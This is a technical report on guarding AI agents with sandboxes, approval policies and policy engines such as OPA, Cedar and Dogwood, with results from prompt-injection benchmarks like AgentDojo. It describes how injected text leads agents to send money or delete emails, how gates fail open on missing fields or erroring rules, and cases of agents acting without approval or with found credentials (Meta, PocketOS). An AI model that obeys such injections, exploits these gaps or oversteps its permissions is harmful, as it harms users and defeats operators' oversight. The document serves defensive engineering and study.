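Codex edits software and runs commands, often on a developer's own computer. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two settings that control Codex. The sandbox mode determines what the commands can technically do. The approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask a person, for example before leaving the sandbox.

In `read-only` mode, Codex can inspect files but not change them. In `workspace-write`, the default for local work, it can also edit files and run commands in the workspace, but network access is off. The workspace is the current folder and the computer's temporary folders. `danger-full-access` removes the sandbox. The `on-request` approval policy makes Codex ask when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, while under `never` it doesn't ask. A `granular` policy keeps some kinds of prompt and automatically rejects the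 others.

| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | What Codex does without asking | What happens beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | `never` | Reads files | The sandbox blocks it, and nobody receives a prompt |
| `read-only` | `on-request` | Reads files and answers questions | Codex asks before it edits, runs commands or uses the network |
| `workspace-write` | `on-request` | Reads files, and edits and runs commands in the workspace | Codex asks before it edits elsewhere or uses the network |
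| `workspace-write` | `never` | The same | The sandbox blocks it, and nobody receives a prompt |
| `danger-full-access` | `never` | Anything the user's account can do | Codex has no sandbox to leave |

Combining `read-only` with `never` gives the strictest setting in the table, because the agent never asks for approval and so cannot get permission to write. With `on-request`, a user can lift the restriction with a click, so the agent can make changes if it asks first. Someone at the keyboard may well prefer that. An unattended job should use `never`, since nobody is there to answer a prompt.

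Combining full access with `on-request` gives much less protection than a user might expect. As Crosley (2026) points out in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, Codex mainly prompts for permission to leave the sandbox or use the network, and full access removes both reasons to ask. Some prompts remain, such as those the user has written rules for, but Codex will not ask every time.

Until recently, Codex had a stricter policy, `untrusted`, under which it ran only commands it recognized as safe reads and asked the user before running any others. Crosley reports that version 0.149.0 removed the policy on 20 August 2026, although OpenAI's page still listed it five days later. When Crosley tried the old setting on the next version, Codex would not start. That is better than ignoring the setting, which would have left users believing they still had the protection.

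The replacement, `on-request`, is weaker in `workspace-write`, because commands that change files inside the workspace now run without a prompt. Users can write rules that require approval for particular commands, such as publishing code to a shared repository, but according to Crosley, OpenAI's documentation limits these rules to commands that run outside the sandbox. Users mostly have to rely on being able to undo edits made inside it. Codex recommends `workspace-write` only for folders under version control, where earlier versions of each file remain available, and `read-only` for other folders.

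Codex also keeps the workspace folders that hold the version history and Codex's own settings read-only, so the agent cannot loosen its restrictions by editing the settings. But a write to the workspace can have effects elsewhere. OpenAI's *Permissions* warns that another program or person may later run an agent-edited script outside the sandbox, with more rights than the agent had.

A sandbox also needs a rule for cases it cannot decide. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that the Linux and Windows sandboxes used to fail open, allowing access to a path if they couldn't work out whether the policy permitted it, and that version 0.150.0 made them fail closed, blocking access instead. Vaughan relies on another developer's guide for this, so the version number is less certain than the principle. OpenAI does confirm that on a Mac, Codex refuses to run a command if the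 system cannot enforce the chosen policy.

OpenAI (2026) has described how it runs Codex internally. Its administrators permit only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` modes, and employees cannot override this. Codex can reach internet addresses on a list of expected destinations and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Many requests to cross the sandbox boundary go to a second model, which OpenAI calls auto-review (see "Human and automated reviewers of proposed writes").

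OpenAI also lets some commands run outside the sandbox without approval because they only read. These include `get`, `describe` and `logs` for inspecting Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The limit is a list of command names, so it resembles a mode of the application. OpenAI doesn't say what rights the account behind those commands has. A read-only account would be much safer, because a mistake in the list couldn't then lead to a change.

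### Harm without write authority

A read-only agent that can see customer records and contact an outside website can still leak data, for example by including private information in the address of a page it requests. Codex users can restrict commands to named sites, but OpenAI warns that such a list doesn't establish whether a permitted site is trustworthy. If anyone can store files on a site, an agent can leak data there as easily as it can download software. An agent that handles private records should be able to reach as few sites as possible, and another agent that never sees those records can do open web research.

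The sandbox doesn't cover every channel either. Codex's newer permission profiles, which combine file and network rules, apply to commands that run on the user's computer. Connected apps and MCP servers have their own controls, so a developer could choose the read-only profile and still have a connected email tool that sends messages. Codex always asks for approval before calling a tool that its author has labelled destructive, but many authors supply no labels, as the registry sample showed. It is safer to disconnect such tools before a session that should only read.

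Some reads cause changes. Opening an email can mark it as read, so a colleague who checks only unread messages misses it. Some queues delete a message once a program has collected it. Following a link in an email may confirm a subscription or use up a single-use login. These all look like reads to the agent, and a token labelled "read" may permit them. Before putting a tool in the "run freely" tier, staff should call it on a test account and check whether anything changed. Where the service offers a way to look at an item without collecting it, staff should give the agent only that option.

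Reading also costs money and uses computing time. Some data services charge by the amount of data a query scans. At $6 per terabyte, a careless query over 20 terabytes costs $120, and an agent that runs it 50 times with small corrections spends $6,000 without changing a single row. Running the queries on a replica protects the checkout from the load but doesn't reduce the bill. The operator needs limits on each query and on the daily total, and the data service has to enforce both, because an agent stuck in a loop is unlikely to notice what it has spent.

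An agent may also find credentials while it reads. Developers leave passwords and access keys in configuration files and old logs, where an agent looks for the cause of a fault. If the agent finds a key with write authority and has a network connection, its own read-only credential no longer limits it. The agent at PocketOS used a token it had found (see "How gates fail").

By default, Codex's read-only mode lets commands read files anywhere on the computer, according to Vaughan. A permission profile can block access to places that usually hold secrets, such as the `.ssh` folder, which holds keys for logging in to other machines, and `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords. But on Linux and Windows, Codex may search for files that match the profile's patterns before the sandbox starts, and only down to a depth the user sets, so it can miss a deeply buried file. And if an older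 `sandbox_mode` setting remains in any configuration file, Codex normally applies that setting and ignores the profile.

Removing the secrets altogether is more reliable. In Codex's cloud version, a setup phase can use passwords and the network to install what the task needs. The service removes the passwords before the agent starts work, and the agent runs offline unless the user has enabled internet access. The same idea applies to the Kubernetes commands that OpenAI approves in advance. Kubernetes stores passwords as well as settings, and `get` can retrieve them if the account is allowed to read them, so an account used for diagnosis should not have that permission.

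Bad advice is the hardest of these harms to prevent by technical means, because a person carries it out. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The Information, which saw the incident report, reported that the agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, an employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and unauthorised staff could access sensitive company and user data for nearly two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

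The agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval. Posting is a write, so a Meta spokesperson understated the agent's part by saying it "took no action aside from providing a response to a question," though the spokesperson was right that the agent did not open the data itself. An approval step would have given the engineer a chance to catch the error, but someone who had asked an agent for the answer might well have approved it without checking. If the agent had been unable to post, the engineer could still have copied the answer into the forum. The employee acted on the post even though it was labeled as AI-generated.

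Limiting the agent would therefore have been only a partial remedy. Meta could also have set the system that controls access to the data to require a second person's review of any change that opened sensitive records to more staff. That check would apply whether the idea for the change came from an agent, a colleague or an old manual.

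## How a policy engine decides on a proposed write

The shop's refund agent needs more than a read-only credential, but a payment token that allows refunds will usually allow a $900 refund as well as a $30 one. The amount and recipient therefore have to be checked each time. A policy engine can do this by applying written rules to a description of each proposed call.

### What Open Policy Agent receives and returns

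Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine that many kinds of software can query. Open Policy Agent's *Introduction* explains that the company Styra created it. It is now a project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body that hosts infrastructure software. Operators used OPA to check changes to their servers before AI agents came along (see "Cloud operations and industrial control").

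OPA works from two collections of facts, both in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The enforcement point sends the `input` with each request, here a description of the tool call. The operator loads the `data` beforehand, such as a list of read-only tools. Rules written in Rego, OPA's own language, combine the two into a result, which OPA sends back.

The enforcement point then forwards the call, refuses it or holds it for a person to review. It must also handle cases where OPA returns an error or no result.

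For a $30 refund, the enforcement point might send this input:

```json
{
  "tool": "refund_order",
  "args": {"order_id": "A1001", "amount": 30, "destination": "card-7731"}
}
```

The shop has loaded this data:

```json
{
  "read_tools": ["look_up_order", "search_refund_policy"],
  "orders": {"A1001": {"paid_with": "card-7731", "refundable": 900}}
}
```

The model generated everything under `args`, so an attacker who has influenced the model may control those values. The order's original payment method comes from the shop's own records. If the agent supplied both the destination and the "original" method, a prompt injection could change both so that they still matched.

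### A policy for the refund agent

In the table of tiers, every card refund needed approval. Suppose the shop has since watched the agent draft several thousand refunds and now trusts it with small ones. Its policy now allows all reads, and refunds of up to $50 to the original payment method. Larger refunds to that method, up to $500, need a person's approval. The policy refuses everything else.

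```rego
package refunds

default decision := "deny"

decision := "allow" if input.tool in data.read_tools

decision := "allow" if {
    valid_refund
    input.args.amount <= 50
}

decision := "ask" if {
    valid_refund
    input.args.amount > 50
    input.args.amount <= 500
}

valid_refund if {
    input.tool == "refund_order"
    order := data.orders[input.args.order_id]
    input.args.destination == order.paid_with
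    input.args.amount > 0
    input.args.amount <= order.refundable
}
```

A rule applies only if every line between its braces holds. Rules with the same name are alternatives, so either a read or a small refund can result in "allow". The `default` line gives the decision when none of them applies. The current syntax puts `if` before a rule's conditions, as shown in Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, the project's guide to Rego. Many older examples omit it and may not load in a current version of OPA.

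| Proposed call | What OPA finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Look up order A1001 | The tool is on the list of read tools | allow |
| Refund $30 to card-7731 | Valid refund, no more than $50 | allow |
| Refund $200 to card-7731 | Valid refund, between $50 and $500 | ask |
| Refund $200 to card-9904 | Not the card that paid, so no rule applies | deny |
| Refund to card-7731, no amount given | The amount cannot be compared with anything, so no rule applies | deny |

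### When a field is missing

The policy refuses the call without an amount even though its author wrote no rule about missing amounts. Suppose the shop had instead listed what the agent may not do:

```rego
default decision := "allow"

decision := "deny" if {
    input.tool == "refund_order"
    input.args.amount > 500
}

decision := "deny" if {
    input.tool == "refund_order"
    input.args.destination != data.orders[input.args.order_id].paid_with
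}
```

This is less strict, because it refuses large refunds and refunds to other accounts but can allow a refund with no amount given. In Rego, an expression that refers to a missing value is undefined, meaning neither true nor false. If the call has no amount, `input.args.amount > 500` is undefined, so the prohibition doesn't apply and the default allows the refund. If the payment service takes a missing amount to mean a full refund, the customer gets back $900 that nobody approved.

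The prohibition on other accounts has the same weakness. According to Open Policy Agent (OPA), even a "not equal" comparison is undefined if one side is missing. If a customer placed an order after the shop last updated OPA's data, OPA has no `paid_with` value for it, and the agent could send a $400 refund to any account. Under the original policy, both calls fail because no permission applies. The example illustrates Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for default deny, because every rule in the list is correct and the mistake is an omission in the call.

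A policy author can use Rego's `not` to add a prohibition that tests for the missing field, but would have to do this for every field that any prohibition mentions. The guide gives a less obvious example of a prohibition that fails because of its own error message. The rule refuses users from places that are not on a list, and uses the `sprintf` function to include the user's name in the explanation. If the name is missing, `sprintf` has no result and the rule doesn't apply, even though the decision doesn't depend on the name. Rego's newer syntax for inserting values into text prints `<undefined>` instead, so the rule still refuses the user.

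A list of prohibitions can be safe if another check rejects incomplete calls first. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a hosted authorisation service whose sample refund rules refuse a call if the amount is too high, the currency is unsupported or the reason code is not on a list. The service also requires every refund call to include an amount, a currency and a reason, and it refuses calls that it cannot evaluate. In a public contest to trick a banking agent protected by the service, 173 of 2,419 refusals were for calls with missing or malformed fields.

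### Conflicts, errors and calls that match nothing

Without the line `input.args.amount > 50` in the refund policy, a $30 refund would satisfy both the rule for "allow" and the rule for "ask". Open Policy Agent (OPA) would then return an error rather than pick the stricter result, because a rule of this kind can have only one value at a time. The `default` line wouldn't prevent the error, because it covers only the case where no rule applies. An author can put rules in order with the keyword `else`, which makes OPA stop at the first match, although the guide advises using it sparingly.

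Some errors never reach the enforcement point. Suppose a rule decodes the user's login token to find their role, and the token is garbled. By default, OPA treats the decoding function's result as undefined and continues evaluating. This is harmless if the rule permits a write, because the rule then doesn't apply, but it can disable a rule that prohibits one. OPA's strict mode stops with an error instead, but it isn't available when a developer compiles the policy to WebAssembly, a format that lets the policy run inside another program.

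An enforcement point therefore has to handle an error differently from a missing result. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, has an add-on that consults OPA before each tool call. If OPA is unreachable or the policy is faulty, the add-on refuses the call, according to AI SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals*. If no rule matches, it runs the call, including any call the policy's author forgot to cover.

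The page's sample policy allows any command its rules don't cover. The rules block `git push`, which publishes code, allow four read-only `git` commands, and require approval when an on-call engineer's agent uses `kubectl`, a tool for controlling Kubernetes. `kubectl` calls for anyone who is not on call therefore run without approval, so the sample checks only the people most likely to have a good reason for using the tool. The page does explain that one line, setting the default to "deny", closes the gap. The sample also omits `if`, so a developer would have to update its syntax for current OPA.

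The add-on has a safer option for MCP tools that an agent discovers while running, since nobody could have written rules for them in advance. If no rule covers a tool, a wrapper sends calls to it to a person for approval, unless the developer has set it to refuse or allow them. But another helper, which AI SDK recommends for local development, allows every call if the application has no policy file. Operators should not use that helper in production, because one missing setting would disable the gate without any visible error. The standard version won't start if it cannot load the policy.

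### Cedar and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, was designed only for authorisation. Each rule either permits or forbids a request. According to its documentation, Cedar denies a request if any rule forbids it, even if other rules permit it. It allows a request if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it, and denies a request if no rule applies. The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision.

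AWS uses Cedar for the policy feature in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the feature's general release on 3 March 2026. Each MCP tool becomes an action that rules can permit or forbid. A prohibition always overrides a permission, so an operator can stop every agent at once by adding one rule that forbids everything, without finding and removing the permissions. AWS's *Common policy patterns* suggests such a rule for emergencies. In the shop's Rego policy above, a similar "deny" rule would conflict with "allow" and cause an error, so the author would have to specify which rule takes precedence.

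Cedar's approach is most open to question in how it handles errors. If a rule causes an error, Cedar skips it. This is safe for a permission that tests a missing amount, because the permission then allows nothing. But if Cedar skips a prohibition for the same reason, a broad permission can let the call through, much as in Rego.

One Cloud Please, a blog about AWS, gives an example with one rule that permits everything and another that forbids any request from outside the administrators' network. The field that records the network is optional. If it is missing, a prohibition that reads it directly causes an error, so Cedar skips that prohibition and permits the request. The fix is for the rule to check first whether the field exists and treat a missing field as the wrong network.

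Cedar skips any rule that produces an error and decides the request using the remaining rules. Its designers considered refusing every request instead, but rejected this because an application that ran well with 100 rules could refuse everything after somebody added a faulty 101st. Skipping seems right for a photo-sharing site. For an agent that pays refunds, however, a few hours of refused payments would probably do less harm than a prohibition that has silently stopped working. Cedar reports which rules failed along with each decision, so an application can refuse whenever the report lists an error. AgentCore uses Cedar's engine and presumably skips faulty rules too.

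AgentCore reduces the problem by checking rules before it accepts them. It generates a description of each tool's inputs, called a schema, and rejects rules that don't fit it. This can catch a misspelled field or a comparison between text and a number. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that an input the tool declares as an "integer" becomes a whole number in Cedar, while one declared as a "number" becomes a decimal. Cedar's `<` sign doesn't work on decimals, which need a separate comparison function. A shop would therefore have to rewrite a whole-dollar rule to use it for a tool that takes dollars and cents.

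Cedar also has no equivalent of "ask", because it always returns "allow" or "deny". AgentCore can get a similar effect by making a permission depend on an earlier approval, which requires rules that can take earlier events into account.

### Rules that depend on earlier calls

The refund policy checks each call separately, so it cannot enforce the daily limit the shop also needs. Microsoft's policy-checking software, the Agent Governance Toolkit, had the same limitation in April 2026, when Microsoft said the toolkit did not yet connect individually harmless calls into sequences.

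The input to a policy engine can include what the agent has already done. Vercel's add-on passes OPA all the messages and tool calls of the current run, so a rule can require approval after a certain number of writes or stop the agent once its total spending reaches a limit. AWS instead extended Cedar with a new language, Dogwood. Dogwood rules can refer to an agent's earlier actions, and AWS released the language as open source in August, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). Existing Cedar rules work in it unchanged.

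AWS's *Temporal policies* gives an example rule that permits a sale of shares only if an approval tool returned "approved" for the same stock and the same number of shares within the previous hour. This match prevents the agent from using an approval for 10 shares to sell 10,000 (see "Tying an approval to the exact change"). The rule depends on a person deciding what the approval tool returns. If the agent could produce "approved" itself, it could satisfy the rule without any review.

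Dogwood can also count events or add up amounts, but only within one session and over at most 24 hours. The application that calls the gateway supplies the session's identifier, and a new session starts with an empty history. The shop's daily refund limit would therefore reset whenever the agent began a new session, which might happen with every customer. To apply a limit across all sessions, the shop must keep a running total in its payment system. The payment system can enforce the limit directly, or the enforcement point can look up the total and include it in the input.

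### Offering a tool is not authorising a call

Many developers control an agent by choosing which tools to give it, and a policy engine can help with that. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how AgentCore leaves tools that the rules would always refuse off the list it shows the agent. A refund agent has no use for the tool that changes a refund limit, so hiding that tool is sensible. But the agent needs the refund tool, and can use it to request either a $30 refund to the right card or a $900 refund to a stranger.

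A tool's input schema also can't determine whether a write should be allowed. It can require the amount to be a number and the destination to be text, but a transfer to an attacker's account would meet both requirements.

For *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), independent researcher Mellafe Zuvic read fixed versions of the public source code of three popular packages to find out whether anything checks the actual values in a call before it runs. Two of the packages, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, are libraries for building agents. The third, the Stripe Agent Toolkit, connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

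None of the three packages did so by default. LangChain and LlamaIndex run the tool the model names with the arguments it supplies, though both let a developer add human review. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer limit the agent's actions and restrict its Stripe key, but within those limits it passes on the model's choice of amount, customer and payment. An application built on any of these packages may well have its own check. Stripe's remote MCP server, which Mellafe Zuvic didn't examine, could also add one.

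To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, with a simulated payment system behind it. LangChain ran the call. ScopeGate, a gate that Mellafe Zuvic wrote for the study, refused the same call because the account was not on the merchant's verified list. It applies five checks in order:

1. The policy must list the tool.
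2. Each restricted argument, such as an account or a web address, must have a permitted value.
3. For a payment or refund, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. If the policy requires it, the call must come with an idempotency key, a unique code by which the payment service can recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. The key has to come from the application, not the model.
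5. Anything that has not passed every check, or that causes an error, is refused.

The shop's Rego policy has no equivalent of the idempotency key. If the agent sends the same $30 refund twice, the policy allows both as long as the order has enough money left to refund. The `refundable` amount only limits the damage from repeated calls. To prevent duplicates, the shop would need to add the key in the enforcement point and require it in the policy.

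ScopeGate allowed none of 48 test calls that it should have refused. The calls included altered spellings of account names, values of the wrong type, unusual amounts and missing idempotency keys. An earlier version had failed one of these tests. That version refused any amount greater than the ceiling, but NaN ("not a number"), which programs produce when a calculation has no valid result, is not greater than anything, so the call was allowed. The current version requires the amount to lie within the range, so it refuses NaN. The error resembles the missing amount in Rego, because both got past a rule defining what to refuse and would have been stopped by a rule defining what to allow.

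In another test, a model played the attacker for 40 rounds and learned after each one why ScopeGate had refused its call. All 29 of its unauthorised attempts failed. ScopeGate also allowed all 10 legitimate calls in a test for false refusals.

These zeros are weaker evidence than they look. One person wrote the gate, the policy and the 48 test calls, and nobody else has published a replication. Only ten legitimate calls were tested. Even if they had been a random sample of a shop's traffic, by the formula used earlier for clean records the gate could still wrongly refuse up to 26% of calls. ScopeGate checks each account against a fixed list, so it is unsurprising that it accepted none that were missing from the list. The tests didn't cover the harder problems of keeping the list correct and making sure that no call reaches the payment system another way. Mellafe Zuvic describes the zeros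 as limited to these tests and attackers, and lists attacks on the policy itself as future work.

The study makes a good case that nothing in the policy, including its lists and limits, may come from a model's output, even indirectly. In the shop's case, the agent must not be able to edit the `paid_with` field of an order. If it could, a prompt injection might lead it to change the card on record and then request a refund to that card, and the request would satisfy every rule in the policy.

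### Inside the application, beside it or at a gateway

The enforcement point can be part of the agent's application. Vercel's add-on works this way, and it can decide without a network connection if the policy is compiled to WebAssembly. This approach is quick and easy to set up, but every application needs its own copy, and updating a rule means reloading the policy in each. An agent that can edit the application's files or run code with the application's rights may also be able to change the gate or read its credentials.

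The policy engine can also run as a separate OPA server, on the same machine as the application or nearby. Several applications can then use the same rules, and an operator can change a limit without redeploying them. The enforcement point usually stays in the application, though, so if a developer forgets to have a tool call checked with the server, the call runs unchecked.

With a gateway, the policy decision and its enforcement both happen outside the agent's application. AgentCore's gateway sits between the agent and its remote tools, checks each call and forwards those that pass. If only the gateway has the credentials for the payment service, the agent cannot issue a refund any other way, which comes closest to complete mediation. The gateway also fails closed in at least one case, refusing every tool call if an administrator forgets to give it permission to consult the policy engine.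 But it can check only the calls that pass through it, so a file editor or a shell inside the agent's own application needs a separate check or a sandbox.

Microsoft's toolkit combines several of these arrangements. It sits between an MCP client and the tool servers, and accepts rules in Rego, Cedar or YAML, a simple settings format. It checks tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model reads them, and inspects what tools return. Microsoft offers it as code libraries for five programming languages, with adapters for more than 20 agent frameworks, so a team can add it to an existing agent without building a gateway.

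For high-risk writes, a gateway that holds the credential is the best of these choices. A check inside the application can still be a useful addition, because it has access to information the gateway may lack, such as the user's request and what the agent has just read.

In all of these placements, the check has no control over what a tool does after the call passes. A general tool such as a shell can perform an action that another tool's rule forbids. AI SDK therefore advises applying the same rule to both tools and refusing any shell command that the check cannot interpret as one clear action.

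### Tests, logs and out-of-date data

Rules are code and can contain mistakes. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* sets out to limit refunds to "$500 or less", but its sample rule requires the amount to be `< 500`, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. That error is on the safe side, but if a rule meant to require approval for refunds of $500 or more used `> 500`, it would let a $500 refund through without approval.

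OPA has its own testing tool, which runs without the agent or the model. A test supplies an input and some data and states the expected decision:

```rego
test_refund_without_amount_is_refused if {
    decision == "deny" with input as {
        "tool": "refund_order",
        "args": {"order_id": "A1001", "destination": "card-7731"}
    } with data.orders as {"A1001": {"paid_with": "card-7731", "refundable": 900}}
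}
```

For the refund policy, the shop should test amounts of $50, $50.01, $500 and $500.01, as well as zero, a negative amount, a missing field, an unknown order and a tool that no rule mentions. It can run the tests automatically whenever somebody edits the rules.

Tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. Cedar's simpler language lets software translate the rules into mathematical formulas and reason about every possible request. In an AWS example, a rule permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition to the exception, so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The new rule permits more, even though it is longer and looks stricter. For example, it allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule denied. The analysis detects this change, which a reviewer could easily miss.

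AgentCore also uses this analysis when a model drafts the rules. An administrator describes a policy in English, the model translates it into Cedar, and the software checks for rules that permit everything, can never apply or refer to nonexistent tools. It can't verify that a rule matches what the administrator meant. Translating "$500 or less" as `< 500` produces a valid rule that wrongly excludes exactly $500, so a person still has to read the result and test the boundaries.

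Even a tested policy may unexpectedly refuse calls. Both Vercel and AWS offer a trial mode, in which the engine records what it would have decided but lets every call through. AI SDK recommends starting this way because the first version of a policy almost always refuses something by accident. The engine blocks nothing during the trial, so the shop should keep its existing human approvals until the trial ends. Vercel's trial mode continues until a developer turns enforcement on, which a team could easily forget to do.

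The logs remain useful after the trial, both for investigating a bad refund and for finding rules that block too much. An operator has to decide whether a call may proceed if the log fails. Vercel's logging function runs separately from the decision, and a failure there doesn't hold up the call or raise an error. Uchibeke's service signs each decision but writes its log entry after returning the answer, so a crash between the two steps could lose the record. Proceeding without waiting for the log is reasonable for routine reads. For payments, the shop may prefer to wait until the log has stored the entry, and Vercel's page explains how to set that up.

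An OPA server can fetch new data at intervals, so outdated data can cause errors between updates even if the rules are right. Suppose the shop updates the data every ten minutes, and a member of staff refunds the whole of order A1001 at 10:02. Until the next update, OPA still has $900 as the refundable amount and would allow the agent to refund another $50. Similarly, an employee whose access the shop has revoked keeps that access until the new list arrives. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of remembered checks for this reason.

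The enforcement point can avoid most of this by fetching the order's current record just before requesting a decision and including it in the input. This adds a little delay and another service that can fail. It suits facts that change often, such as the refundable amount, but isn't needed for a list of read-only tools, which can safely be updated later. The refundable amount can still change in the short gap between the decision and the payment, so the payment system should make the final check that the money is still available.

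### How much delay a check adds

Uchibeke measured the hosted service over 1,000 requests. The median decision took 53 milliseconds, and 95% took no more than about 63. Checking the rules took about 15 of the 53 milliseconds, and most of the rest went on looking up the agent's credentials and signing the decision. These times exclude time spent travelling over the network, so a user would wait somewhat longer. Uchibeke founded the company that sells the service, and nobody independent has published a measurement.

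Running the same checks locally was slower, with a median of 174 milliseconds, because the software started a new Python process for every decision. Local checks can be much faster. Microsoft reports less than a millisecond per call for typical rules in its own benchmark, but that time covers only rule evaluation, so it isn't comparable with the 53 milliseconds.

Checking 20 tool calls at 53 milliseconds each would add about a second to a task, plus network time. According to Uchibeke, a typical tool takes between 200 milliseconds and several seconds to run, and the model also needs time to write each call. Speed is therefore a poor reason to skip the check on refunds. The delay matters more for an agent that makes thousands of small reads, but the operator could check those inside the application and send only the writes through a gateway.

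## What tests of policy gates have found

A policy can pass every test of its rules and still refuse too much legitimate work or permit a harmful action that nobody thought of. To check for these failures, researchers put an agent in a simulated bank or office, plant hostile text in what it reads, and compare runs with and without a gate.

### How AgentDojo keeps score

Most of these researchers use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It has four suites of tasks, set in banking, travel booking, office work (email, calendar and files) and the messaging service Slack. Version 1.2.2 has 97 ordinary tasks, and each suite has its own attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in its suite gives 949 runs, each with the attacker's instruction in material that the agent may read while working for the user.

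AgentDojo scores the user's task and the attack separately, so both can succeed in the same run, or neither. Task completion is the share of runs in which the agent did what the user asked. The attack success rate is the share in which the attacker's goal was achieved. A program usually judges this from the final state of the simulated accounts and files. Researchers also run the 97 tasks without attacks to see how much ordinary work the gate prevents.

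The attack success rate is easy to misread because attacks attempted, attacks executed and harm done are three different counts. If the agent requests a transfer to the attacker and the gate refuses it, the attack has been attempted but not executed. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports this problem in its test of a gate on all four AgentDojo suites. One Slack goal requires the agent to invite an outsider, add them to a channel and remove them again, and AgentDojo scores it by the calls the agent requested. In 11 of 105 runs, the gate refused all three calls and AgentDojo still recorded a success. The reported rate was therefore 10.5%, although no attack had executed.

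AgentDojo's attack success score can also be too low. In the banking suite, agents sometimes made a payment that the attacker had prompted but sent it to somebody the user already knew. The user lost money, but AgentDojo didn't count the attack as a success because the attacker didn't receive the payment.

### A gate compiled from a written policy

NOMOS turns a policy written in ordinary English into rules that software can enforce. It splits the policy into clauses, and a language model proposes rules for each one in five separate attempts. Each rule names some tools and a condition from a fixed list. NOMOS keeps the rules that appear in a majority of the attempts. The gate then decides in microseconds without calling a model. It takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the user approved.

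After the model drafts a rule and before the vote, ordinary code checks whether the rule can work. Many of the model's drafts could not. For example, a shop's policy said to authenticate the customer first, and the model wrote a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate customers. When Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks, 8 of 14 rules for an airline and 3 of 5 for the shop could not work.

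These checks don't catch a rule that runs as written but states the wrong policy. A telecoms rule barred the agent from requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is the only time it should request payment. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations through the gate. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. An operator with logs from before the gate was added could run the same test.

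The banking policy became three rules. The agent may send money only to someone the user has named or who already appears in the account's history. A new password must come from the user. The agent may make only changes that the user has asked for in their messages.

| Agent model | Gate | Attacker's call attempted | Attacker's goal reached | Injected payment to a known payee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
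| Gemma 4 26B | No | 49.3% | 46.5% | Not reported |
| Gemma 4 26B | Yes | 42.4% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 47.8% | 44.1% | Not reported |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 40.7% | 0% | 7.9% |

With the gate on, both agents still attempted the attack in about four in ten runs, so the zeros come from the gate's refusals, not from more careful agents.

As the last column shows, the Llama agent still sent $41,250 to known payees on the attacker's instructions, $40,000 of it in a task where the user had only asked a question. The third rule should have prevented this, but its code treats any payment to a known payee as one the user requested. Yu and colleagues haven't tested a stricter rule that would allow a payment only if the user requested that specific payment. In the office suite, a similarly loose rule let the Llama agent delete 37 of the user's emails on an attacker's instructions. AgentDojo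 counted none of these payments or deletions as successful attacks.

The cost in ordinary work varied enormously between suites, as these results for the Gemma agent show.

| Suite | Attack success, no gate | Attack success, gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | Ordinary tasks completed, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
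| Office | 7.3% | 0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

In Slack, a typical job is to open a link that a colleague posted and send a summary to the team. The user hasn't named the link, so the rule that stops the attack also blocks this job. In banking, the user has usually named the payee or paid them before. The exception is a new bill whose account number appears only in the bill itself, and the gate blocked that payment. *AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) reports a similar result from a small test of a different gate on the banking suite, which blocked all seven of the attacker's calls and one legitimate first payment. The refund agent from the earlier sections should do well under such a rule, because the card to refund is in the shop's own records. An agent that pays new suppliers would need a person to confirm each one.

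### A separate permission for each call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a gate that issues a signed token for each call it approves. In the paper's sample banking policy, a token for a transfer lasts 30 seconds and works once. The agent must already hold permission to check the balance, and the recipient must come from a trusted source, meaning the user's request or a field the policy's author has marked as reliable.

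The evaluation covered all 949 attacked AgentDojo tasks with two models. The attack success rate fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4, while completion of ordinary tasks fell by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points, respectively. This is a much better trade-off than NOMOS achieved in Slack, although the studies used different models and policies. The difference is probably due in part to the policy author's ability to mark some fields as reliable, which lets the agent act on what it reads there. But this flexibility also leaves room for mistakes. Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because the policy author had left a field unlabelled or an argument unprotected.

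Other attacks succeeded because the attacker only wanted the agent to say something, such as recommending a particular place to the user, which no gate on tool calls can stop. The 949 runs with GPT-5.4 included the same goals and no attack succeeded, so the model must be partly responsible for that result. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran each test only once. On InjecAgent, a second benchmark, the gate was less effective with GPT-4o. It cut attack success from 23.2% to 8.6%, and task completion under attack fell by about 12 percentage points.

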